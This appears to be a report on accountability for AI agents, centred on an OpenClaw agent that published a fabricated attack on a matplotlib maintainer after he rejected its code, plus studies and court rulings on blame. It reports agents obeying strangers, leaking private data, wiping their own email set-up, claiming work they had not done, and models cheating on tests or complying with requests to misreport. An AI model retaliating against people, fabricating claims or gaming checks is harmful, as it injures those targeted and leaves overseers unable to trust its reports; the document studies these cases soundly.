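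As of 4 December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues consider its built-in delay its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not start until the middle of 2028.

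## The OpenClaw agent that attacked a software volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh's character after he rejected its code. Unlike Hugging Face, which learned from OpenAI whose models had broken into its systems, Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent or which company's model it used. He described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog.

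### A rejected contribution

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. AI tools had produced a surge of poor contributions, so the maintainers required every new contribution to involve a human who could show that they understood the change.

An account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib run faster. Shambaugh recognised the account as an AI agent and closed the proposal. He had set the task aside as practice for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to make the change himself. The maintainers later concluded that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted it from a human either.

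The agent then published a blog post of roughly 1,100 words about him. It had gone through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and had searched the internet for personal details. It accused him of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity and a fear that AI would make him redundant. It also invented some of the details. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that the agent posted a link to the attack in the discussion of its rejected code. The agent later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

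Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is only his impression, but it suggests that the post did some damage. He was better able than most to defend himself, because he already knew how such agents worked and could spend hours that day writing a reply. He worried about people who could not defend themselves, and about an employer's AI tool one day finding the post and treating it as true.

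### What the agent was connected to

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on their own computer. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. OpenClaw connects a language model of the owner's choice to messaging services, tools, a long-term memory and a scheduler. By default, the scheduler wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. Text files hold the agent's instructions, personality and memories, and OpenClaw gives the model the main files at every turn. The agent can edit any of these files, including SOUL.md, which describes its personality.

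This agent had its own account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. It also had a website with a blog and, according to Nguyen and colleagues, an account on X. It described itself as a scientific coding specialist. A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced its profile photograph to Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943. (Crabs and lobsters are a running joke among OpenClaw users.)

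### What the operator said

Shambaugh publicly asked the agent's operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. He says they came forward six days after the attack, though Nguyen and colleagues say it took more than a week. The operator never gave a name, and nobody could check their story.

In a statement reproduced in The Shamblog's final post, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes, and to schedule nearly all of its own work. They had also told it to blog often so they could read about its activities without receiving messages. When it reported that somebody had commented on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. When the agent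 reported the angry reactions, they told it only to act more professionally.

They had run the agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from their personal data. They had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The operator also published the agent's personality file. Much of it is ordinary advice to be brief, resourceful and funny. It also described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to champion free speech and not to stand down when it was right. Shambaugh thought the file was remarkably tame. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards.

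The operator did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and it stopped.

### Who was responsible for the post

Outsiders could not tell how much of this the operator had directed. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded that online information was not enough to determine whether MJ Rathbun was an agent or a person posing as one. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but that an owner could just as easily tell it to.

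In The Shamblog's third post, Shambaugh uses the agent's public GitHub activity to show that the agent worked for 59 hours without a real break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. The agent also researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could. This is good evidence that software did the writing, but weaker evidence that nobody asked for the attack, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours.

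Shambaugh put rough odds on three explanations, and the operator would have something different to answer for under each.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | What the operator would have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | Giving an agent a public blog and almost no supervision |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The attack itself |
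| A person wrote the attack and pretended to be an agent | 5% | The attack itself |

Most likely, either the operator wrote the combative lines in the personality file or the agent added them while editing its own file. If the operator wrote them, an attack like this was predictable, even if the operator did not want one. The operator said they did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared.

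If the agent added them, the case comes close to the responsibility gap that Matthias described. But the operator had chosen software that encourages the agent to rewrite its own personality, and had told it to answer critics without asking. Although the operator could not have foreseen this post about this person, they could have foreseen that such an agent might eventually publish something hostile about someone who rejected its code.

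Any responsibility gap also ended once the operator learned of the attack. They then had the knowledge and control that Matthias requires for responsibility, because they could have deleted the post or switched off the agent within minutes.

In a comment on GitHub, the agent argued that its operator was not responsible, because the operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the attack, and because an operator cannot discipline an agent as a boss disciplines an employee. Shambaugh warned against reading much into the comment, since the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself. The argument is also weak. A boss who gives no guidance until something goes wrong is usually more to blame, and an operator can switch an agent off, which is more power than any boss has over an employee.

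DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that people with authority behave better partly because they know they could lose their job or their standing by misusing it. An agent has neither to lose, a point close to Bryson's remark that penalties cannot deter a machine. Rathbun's operator was anonymous and had little to fear either.

### How open interaction hides the people responsible

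Interaction makes a machine's behaviour harder to predict, as in Matthias's example of the office lifts. Open interaction also makes it harder to work out afterwards who caused the behaviour.

The first problem is that people other than its owner can influence an agent. In the experiment behind *Agents of Chaos*, 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of OpenClaw agents fail. The agents had email, a chat service and permission to run commands on their own virtual machines. They did most of what non-owners asked, as long as the requests did not look harmful. One agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails. Another disclosed its owner's social security number, bank account and medical details.

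Better engineering may not fully solve this. A language model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's message as the same kind of text, so it can't reliably tell them apart. Any comment on GitHub could have worked as an instruction to MJ Rathbun.

Each exchange can also change the agent, because it saves memories and may edit its own files. The agent that attacked Shambaugh may therefore have differed from the one its operator set up. Shambaugh speculates that an agent that starts out as a helpful coding specialist, with instructions to have opinions and be resourceful, might come to treat a rejection as an attack on its identity. Nobody can rule this out without the full history of the agent's files.

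Some of the influences on an agent are other agents. The operator said that MJ Rathbun had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. Shapira and colleagues saw how one agent's output can set off another's. One of their agents, Ash, described on Moltbook an incident involving a researcher's secret, and an agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. In a more benign case, two other agents in the study compared notes on a researcher's suspicious requests and agreed to be more careful. But an investigator cannot assume that every apparent agent is an AI, because a Tsinghua University study that Shambaugh cites estimated that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

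The party everyone can see often can't answer for what happened. For example, a researcher who did not own Ash asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email set-up, and its owner had to reinstall everything. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

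Ash did the damage, but the researcher had pressed for it, the owner had not supplied the right tool, and the model's developer had trained it to be helpful to whoever was writing to it. Shapira and colleagues ask who is responsible in such cases and say they do not have the answer. The researcher seems the best candidate here because they approved the wipe twice. This is easy to establish only because the laboratory knew everyone who took part and kept the conversations. If a stranger had done the same to MJ Rathbun, there might have been no record of the conversation or of who the stranger was.

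*Agents of Chaos* shows that these failures happen but does not measure how often, because the researchers were looking for them in early-stage software. The agents in the study rarely used their scheduler to pursue their own goals unless a human had explicitly told them how. MJ Rathbun's operator reported telling the agent to schedule its own work and to reply without asking. If that account is true, a person chose the agent's autonomy, as Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles would suggest.

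In the same week, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had made up the quotations, and the reporter responsible apologised. Its statement drew more than 1,300 comments. In both cases an AI system had generated falsehoods about Shambaugh, but this time readers knew whom to question, because Ars Technica had a named reporter, an editor and a reputation to protect.

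### Was accountability impossible?

Nguyen and colleagues used OpenClaw to illustrate their claim that some arrangements make accountability unachievable. From their literature review and interviews, they identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability, grouped into nine categories. They turned each condition into a question, such as whether anyone can trace a harmful outcome to a particular person or decision. They answered these questions for OpenClaw using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis, and found that 17 of the conditions were present.

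Some of the conditions concern the supply chain. OpenClaw's developers, the model companies, add-on developers, the platforms and the operators all contribute, and OpenClaw's licence disclaims all liability. Others concern the agent's ability to rewrite its own personality, or the lack of any register of who runs which agent. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the conditions reinforce one another. For example, a system is harder to supervise as it runs when nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. They found no sign of three conditions: people deferring to the AI's judgement, claims that the system was too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

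They call the result "constitutive" unaccountability. An ordinary obstacle, such as a missing document, interferes with an existing accountability relationship. Under a constitutive condition, there is no such relationship, because nobody in the arrangement can fill the role of the one who answers. They compare this to being a company director, which takes more than expertise because the position exists only if an institution's rules create it. Similarly, more effort or better questions will not help Shambaugh if no rule connects the agent to a person who must reply.

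Some conditions need only existing measures, such as naming a person in charge. Most need new rules, which those who benefit from the current rules may resist. In the most extreme cases, no rule could work, because today's AI systems cannot experience punishment or remorse. Governments can then only hold humans responsible, whether or not they were at fault, or restrict the system's use.

The operator's appearance complicates this argument in the OpenClaw case, because it showed that there had been someone who could answer for the agent all along. Nguyen and colleagues could reply that the operator came forward by choice and stayed anonymous, so no forum had power over this person. In Mark Bovens's terms, the operator gave a partial explanation and the public judged it, but the only consequence was the loss of the agent, so accountability was weak but not absent.

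No one found out whether stronger accountability was possible. GitHub, the model companies and whoever rented out the server may well have held account or payment records, although Shambaugh wrote that such attacks leave "zero traceability". US courts can order companies to reveal who is behind an anonymous account when somebody has a plausible defamation claim. Shambaugh might have lost such a claim because much of the post was opinion, but he would have had somebody to sue. He also found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt.

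The score of 17 is also less damning than it sounds. Three of the conditions are that the agent is not a legal person, is not a natural person and cannot learn from consequences as people do. These are true of every AI system on the market, including those whose makers are easy to sue. Another condition is that the agent acted too fast for human oversight. Speed was the problem at PocketOS, but MJ Rathbun's operator had told it not to ask, and its speed would not have mattered if it had needed approval to publish.

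Not knowing who ran the agent caused much more trouble than its human persona did, though Nguyen and colleagues also emphasize the persona. They call the case an inversion of the usual one, in which people know that they are dealing with a machine and which human runs it. Here only the agent was visible, under a human name. But Shambaugh had identified it as an AI agent before it attacked him, and Willison noticed that its profile was full of crustacean emoji.

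The scoring depends heavily on judgement. One member of the team coded all the interviews, and the others reviewed the results in discussion. The team did not measure agreement because, they said, their categories were still changing. They applied the finished questions only to OpenClaw, which they describe as the most autonomous agent system with public documentation. It is hard to know whether a well-governed system, such as a regulated medical device, would score much lower until someone tries the questions on one.

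### Tracing agents to their owners

If the arrangement is the problem, the obvious remedy is to connect each agent to a person. But Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Owns This Agent?* that there is still no reliable way to trace a harmful agent to the account that deployed it. Participants in a workshop at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, warned of a "traceability crisis" because today's logins and activity records assume that an identifiable human takes each action online, according to IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*.

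The simplest proposal is an identifier that marks an account as an agent and that other websites can check. Shambaugh already knew the account was an agent, but an identifier might have made some readers of its blog more sceptical. It would matter more where agents pass as people. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and made edits under a name almost identical to an administrator's. Agents also invented human identities during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In cases like these, the developer or the platform would have to attach the identifier, because an agent posing as a person could leave it off.

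A register of owners would have changed Shambaugh's case more. Suppose GitHub had required a verified name and contact details from anyone running an agent. Shambaugh could have complained on the first day, and GitHub could have forwarded his complaint without revealing the operator's identity to him. If the operator had ignored it, a court could have ordered GitHub to release the name. Knowing this, the operator might have read the agent's posts before they went up.

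Registration has drawbacks. Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a register is a tempting target for hackers. Keeping the names confidential unless a court asks for them would help people who need anonymity, but hackers could still steal the names. People who want to use agents for harassment would also try to avoid registering, including the kind of person Shambaugh fears, who could use a hundred agents to defame thousands of people.

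Enforcement would therefore fall to platforms. Shambaugh points out that no company can shut OpenClaw agents down, because the software runs on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. But agents still need somewhere to publish. GitHub hosted both MJ Rathbun's account and its blog, so it could have taken both down without knowing who ran the agent. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve the evidence. He has called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, which platforms would have a duty to enforce.

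It is hard to say how many people such rules would protect. In November 2026, nine months after the attack, the researcher Matias (2026) was still asking online whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents.

### Activity logs and limits on what agents may do

A register would have identified the operator, but to establish what they did, Shambaugh needed records of the operator's messages and of each change to the personality file. He had only the agent's public activity on GitHub. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, which probably erased any private records there.

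A log held by someone other than the operator could have shown whether the operator ordered the attack, approved it or knew nothing about it. The operator's degree of blame would be very different in each case. The software around the agent would have to produce the log, because Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes report work they have not done. The log would also contain private messages, so whoever stored it would need strict limits on who could read it and for how long.

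The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in the same month as the attack. Shapira and colleagues list its priorities as agent identity, authorisation and security. A shared identity standard could let GitHub and several model companies recognise the same agent, even when its operator switches models. An authorisation standard could separate permission to submit code from permission to publish articles about named people. But NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so they would have protected Shambaugh only if OpenClaw had built them into its default settings or GitHub had required them.

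These measures would mostly have helped after the attack, whereas DeBardeleben's proposal could have prevented it. He argues that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. For MJ Rathbun, that would have meant having a person or a separate program check each post before it went online. A person who approved the attack would also have been clearly responsible for it.

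Using a second program to check the first is cheaper than using a person, but both programs may make the same mistakes. In one test, Shapira and colleagues told two agents that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both agents dismissed the claim after checking through one of those accounts, and each took the other's agreement as further confirmation. The claim was false, but an impostor could have given the same answer. A human reviewer could have telephoned the owner. However, human review requires someone willing to do it, and Rathbun's operator had set up the agent so that they would not have to review its work.

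## Experiments on how delegating to AI changes honesty and blame

MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent broad instructions, paid little attention to what it did, and later said they had not asked for the attack. Psychologists have tested whether people behave less honestly when they delegate to AI in this way, and whether others blame them less.

### Reporting dice through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported each result and earned one US cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

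In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to hand the job to a simple program. Those who delegated instructed the program in one of three ways:

- **Rules:** they wrote down which number the program should report for each face of the die.
- **Examples:** they picked one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one inflated some of the rolls and one contained only sixes.
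- **A goal:** they turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

A second study, of another 801 people, made delegation optional. One group of 205 again had to report the rolls themselves. The others were each offered one method of delegating and could use it or report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated, whichever method they were offered. Their results were almost the same as in the first study.

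| Method | Share who stayed honest | People in study 1 | People in study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% | 152 | 205 |
| Rules | about 75% | 142 | 104 |
| Examples | about 50% | 150 | 103 |
| A goal | about 15% | 153 | 99 |

The last figure needs some care because Köbis and colleagues counted anyone who moved the dial away from "maximize accuracy" as cheating at least partly. Only one of the seven settings was honest, so people who turned the dial at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. The pattern held when the researchers compared the totals that people reported or requested, and when they relabelled the two ends of the dial. But neither check shows how many people thought of a middle setting as cheating.

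The drop from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers, because people who wrote rules had to state the lie explicitly. One possible reason for the drop is that someone reporting without delegating had to lie eight times to earn the full 60 cents, while a rule writer decided once.

### Profiting without asking for it

Most people would like more money but don't want to see themselves as cheats. Köbis and colleagues propose that a vague instruction lets them profit from cheating without seeing themselves that way. A rule that turns every 2 into a 6 is plainly a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the program to work out the details and can believe they never asked for a false report. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan compares this to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

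People can also hint in ordinary language. Scientific American quotes a participant who told the AI to do the right thing but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Yet when 390 people wrote their own instructions, only about 25% of the instructions were requests to cheat by the writers' own account, or 40% according to independent raters. Those shares are much closer to the result for rules than to that for the dial. People also did not clearly request more cheating from AI agents than from human agents. The danger seems to come mainly from controls that let people select profit as a setting.

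In a follow-up experiment, *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues told people which settings caused which behaviour. This did not reduce cheating, but changing the wording of the settings did. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, people were less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". If people had cheated only because they were unsure what the program would do, telling them should have stopped them. They may be more comfortable with cheating when the setting isn't labelled as cheating.

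It is still unclear whether people who delegate to AI feel less answerable. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers. The evidence for the mechanism therefore comes only from what people did.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegated their choices in a game where a group had to avoid a shared loss. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people behaved no less generously when a partner had chosen to let a language model decide than when the model had taken over at random. Neither experiment tested lying for money, so they limit how far the die-roll result generalises but do not contradict it.

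### People refuse more often than AI models do

Someone who wants to cheat through another person has to find someone willing to do it. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the written instructions and paid them more the closer they came to what the instructor wanted. When the instruction was to cheat fully, about half still reported the dice rolls honestly, even though this lowered their pay.

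AI models complied much more often. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of these requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The researchers then ran a tax game in which people earned money by sorting numbers and declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. The models complied with roughly 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two games, human agents complied with 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully.

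Delegating a harmful task to a machine instead of a person can remove both the chance that the agent will refuse, which would protect the victim, and the additional person to hold responsible if the agent agrees.

The researchers also tested three warnings: a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the developer's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. The ban at the end of the user's message worked best. In the die-roll game, it was the only one of the six versions that stopped GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from cheating most of the time. GPT-4, the oldest model, responded to all six. A developer could add such a ban automatically, but would have to anticipate each kind of cheating and write a ban for it.

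All four models date from 2023 and 2024. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested seven newer ones on programming tasks in which one of the tests contradicted the written specification. The instructions mentioned both but did not state which took priority. Five models cheated to pass the test, in 88% of the comparable runs, while two Claude models followed the specification. When the researchers added a sentence stating which took priority, none of the seven cheated in 280 runs. The experiment shows that a vague instruction can lead models to cheat even when the user is honest. It did not test whether newer models would refuse a user who wanted them to cheat.

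### Vague instructions also reduce the user's blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the United Kingdom and the United States to judge a fictional crime in which an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user, Henry Brown. About 160 participants each read one of three versions and rated Brown's blame and the AI's separately, from 0 to 100.

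| Version of the story | Brown's blame | The AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and it chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| Brown mentions his political ambitions, and the AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Leaving the method to the AI cut Brown's blame by more than a third. He may deserve less blame, since he never asked for a crime, but someone who hoped the AI would break the law could type the same request. Rahwan makes a similar point about activity logs. A log would show that a user wrote "maximize my profit" but not whether the user meant it as a veiled request to cheat, so logs would be less useful against someone who had learned to hint.

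In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer. In the vague version, the developer had skipped security tests that might have caught the problem. Participants thought the developer caused the theft about as much as the AI did, and Brown's ratings fell. Carro and Lagnado say this goes against the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible. However, Matthias argued that blaming people would be unfair, not that nobody would do it. The developer was also careless, so even Matthias could accept that the developer deserved some blame.

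### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

US courts cannot assign fault to an AI system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how jurors might reassign blame they would have given to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each one two of four stories. In one of the four, as in the PocketOS case, an AI deletes business data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

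About 36% of the jurors who passed the attention checks blamed the AI in at least one story. Three of them gave the same first answer to a story about a leaked manuscript but different second answers.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
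| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Juror B increased everyone's share in proportion. Juror C moved blame to the victim and the user, and reduced the deployer's share. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law deducted the victim's share of the fault, the victim would be entitled to $90,000 under juror A's answer and $75,000 under juror C's.

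The victim's or user's share rose in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Many of these jurors scaled up the remaining shares, as juror B did, but in 26 answers the increase was larger than scaling could explain. Some jurors may just have changed their minds, a possibility that can't be ruled out because no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list. Still, telling jurors that a machine cannot be at fault does not lead all of them to blame the company that deployed it. A judge might have to tell them to add the AI's share to the deployer's, much as the law adds an employee's share to the employer's.

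### Cars with a human driver

Experiments on cars seem to disagree about whether people blame machines more than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 people read six stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash. Some read about human drivers and others about automated ones, and those who read about automated drivers blamed the driver more. But in a 2020 experiment by Awad and colleagues, as summarized by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, people blamed the machine less when it shared control of a car with a human and both made mistakes.

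The two results are compatible, since people may judge a machine harshly when it drives alone but blame the human more when there is one at the wheel. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that people blamed drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Such a driver fits the idea of a moral crumple zone better than Rafaela Vasquez, who had time to brake.

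### An AI with a name and a hobby

MJ Rathbun had a human name and a profile picture. A company might hope that people would blame a human-like AI instead of the company. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether this happens by giving 101 people a story about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Half of them read a version in which the AI was called Tony, made intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company, the company's AI team and the government.

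Participants assigned Tony 10% of the responsibility, compared with 6% for the nameless AI, and assigned the company 23% when the AI was Tony, compared with 29% when it was nameless. These results are weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, and neither difference would have passed the usual threshold in a two-tailed test. Because the shares had to total 100%, any extra blame for Tony also had to reduce someone else's share. In an earlier experiment, Joo had 163 people rate each party separately. They again blamed the human-like AI more, but they did not blame the company less.

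Nguyen, Xu and colleagues also found that jurors who saw everyday AI systems as more human-like were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the stories. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* also used separate ratings of responsibility, which averaged 70 out of 100 for the company and 49 for the AI. Ratings of the AI clustered around 0, 50 and 100, which suggests that people disagree about whether a machine can be responsible. On this evidence, giving an AI a personality would do little to protect its maker from blame.

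### From the laboratory to companies and courts

Participants in the die-roll game could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and none risked a job or a lawsuit. Köbis and colleagues point out that the game predicts some real behaviour, including fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. But a manager who tells an AI to raise profits has more to gain and more to lose than a participant, and works with colleagues who may object or join in. The experiments did not include teams, so they cannot show how often companies cheat by delegating to AI. Köbis and colleagues mention one possible example, rent-setting software marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued its maker, RealPage, in 2024.

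The choice to delegate may also differ at work, where an employer can require its staff to use an AI. After trying both doing the tasks themselves and delegating them, 74% of participants said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the die-roll studies.

The blame experiments are further from a real courtroom. Their participants read a short story and decided alone, while real jurors hear witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Discussion might correct a juror who shifts blame from the machine to the victim, or it might persuade others to do the same. We can't tell which from real verdicts, because jurors never record how much they blamed the AI.

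The die-roll studies are more useful as evidence about product design. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development quotes Nils Köbis calling for limits on vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive areas such as finance and healthcare. A customer who turns a dial to "maximize profit" may be able to say they never asked for false reports, but a company that sells the dial after reading these studies would find it much harder to say it didn't expect the cheating.

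## When a company says its AI acted on its own: court rulings, California's law and the FTC

A company sued over its AI system can blame the system. Some mock jurors in the blame experiments gave the AI a share of the fault, but tribunals and legislators have been less receptive to this defense, at least when the company says only that the AI acted on its own. It is harder to know how to respond when the company says that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do, which is the claim behind Matthias's responsibility gap.

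### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. It also linked to a page on the site where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after travel.

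Moffatt bought a ticket each way, applied for a refund within a week and then spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon but no refund.

Air Canada told the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of an argument that Air Canada never explained, though later writers, including the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, attribute it to the airline.

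Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and customers did not have to check one part of it against another.

To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Rivers found for Moffatt on every point, but had little evidence about carelessness because Air Canada didn't explain what kind of program the chatbot was. An airline with records of thorough testing would have had a better defence. The case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a company could show that it had taken care and that its chatbot's mistake was unforeseeable.

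The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages. The small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but California legislators later cited it as a reason to act.

### Google's AI search summaries

Google lost a more significant case in Germany on 28 May 2026, when Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled in favour of two related publishing companies. In January, somebody had searched for one of the companies together with the German word for a scam, a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. Google displayed an "AI overview", a summary that its AI writes from search results. The overview began with "Yes" and accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions, changing names to avoid identification and ignoring letters. It cited a law firm's warning about a different business, which none of the linked pages connected with the publishers.

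The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. Eight days after the complaint, a search still produced a similar overview.

Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's information, so it had to act only if somebody notified it of an obvious violation. German courts give ordinary search engines this protection because the internet would be unusable without them and they cannot check every page they list. The Munich court refused to extend it to AI overviews because people can search the web without them and Google can check an overview against its sources. This overview also had its own wording and structure, and it made claims that appeared in none of its sources. The court concluded that the overview was Google's own statement, since only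 Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.

Google's lawyers also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a company is liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this rule to magazine covers, because some people read only the front page. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Google relied on what users supposedly knew already, so the court did not have to decide whether a prominent warning in the overview would have helped.

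### When unpredictability counts against the company

Matthias treats a machine's unpredictability as a reason to excuse its maker, but in the Munich case unpredictability helped the publishers. The overviews had changed by the time of the hearing, and Google argued that there was nothing left to prohibit. The judges disagreed because, even on Google's own account, nobody could be sure that the algorithms would not produce the same claims again (LG München I, 2026, official German text).

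Google could also invoke freedom of expression, but the court gave that interest less weight because an algorithm had generated the opinion and no person had formed it. It regarded the overview mainly as part of Google's business. A newspaper columnist who sincerely held the same view would have had a stronger claim to protection, although the false facts behind the view would still have weakened that claim.

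The publishers sought an injunction rather than damages, so the court did not have to consider whether Google could have foreseen the error. Under the German rule it applied, a court can order whoever causes this kind of interference to stop, regardless of fault, so the ruling is not evidence that Google deserved blame for the first overview. If Google repeats the claims, the court can fine it up to €250,000 each time or have its managers detained.

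The judges also worried that nobody would have to answer for some false claims, and they counted this as a reason to hold Google liable. The publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the claims, and if Google had to correct only obvious falsehoods, it would not have to answer for one that took some research to expose. Deborah Johnson similarly argues that a responsibility gap will open only if people let it.

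Google said on 12 June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters). It described the case as about "specific and narrow errors", not how overviews work in general. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) quotes Google as saying that overviews are meant to "reflect" information already on the web, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that no linked page contained the connection.

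### A different view from Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, another German court took a different view of AI search results. In LG Berlin II (2026), the court rejected a perfume company's trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the judges thought users saw such summaries as drawn from other websites. In their view, the search company provided only the technical framework.

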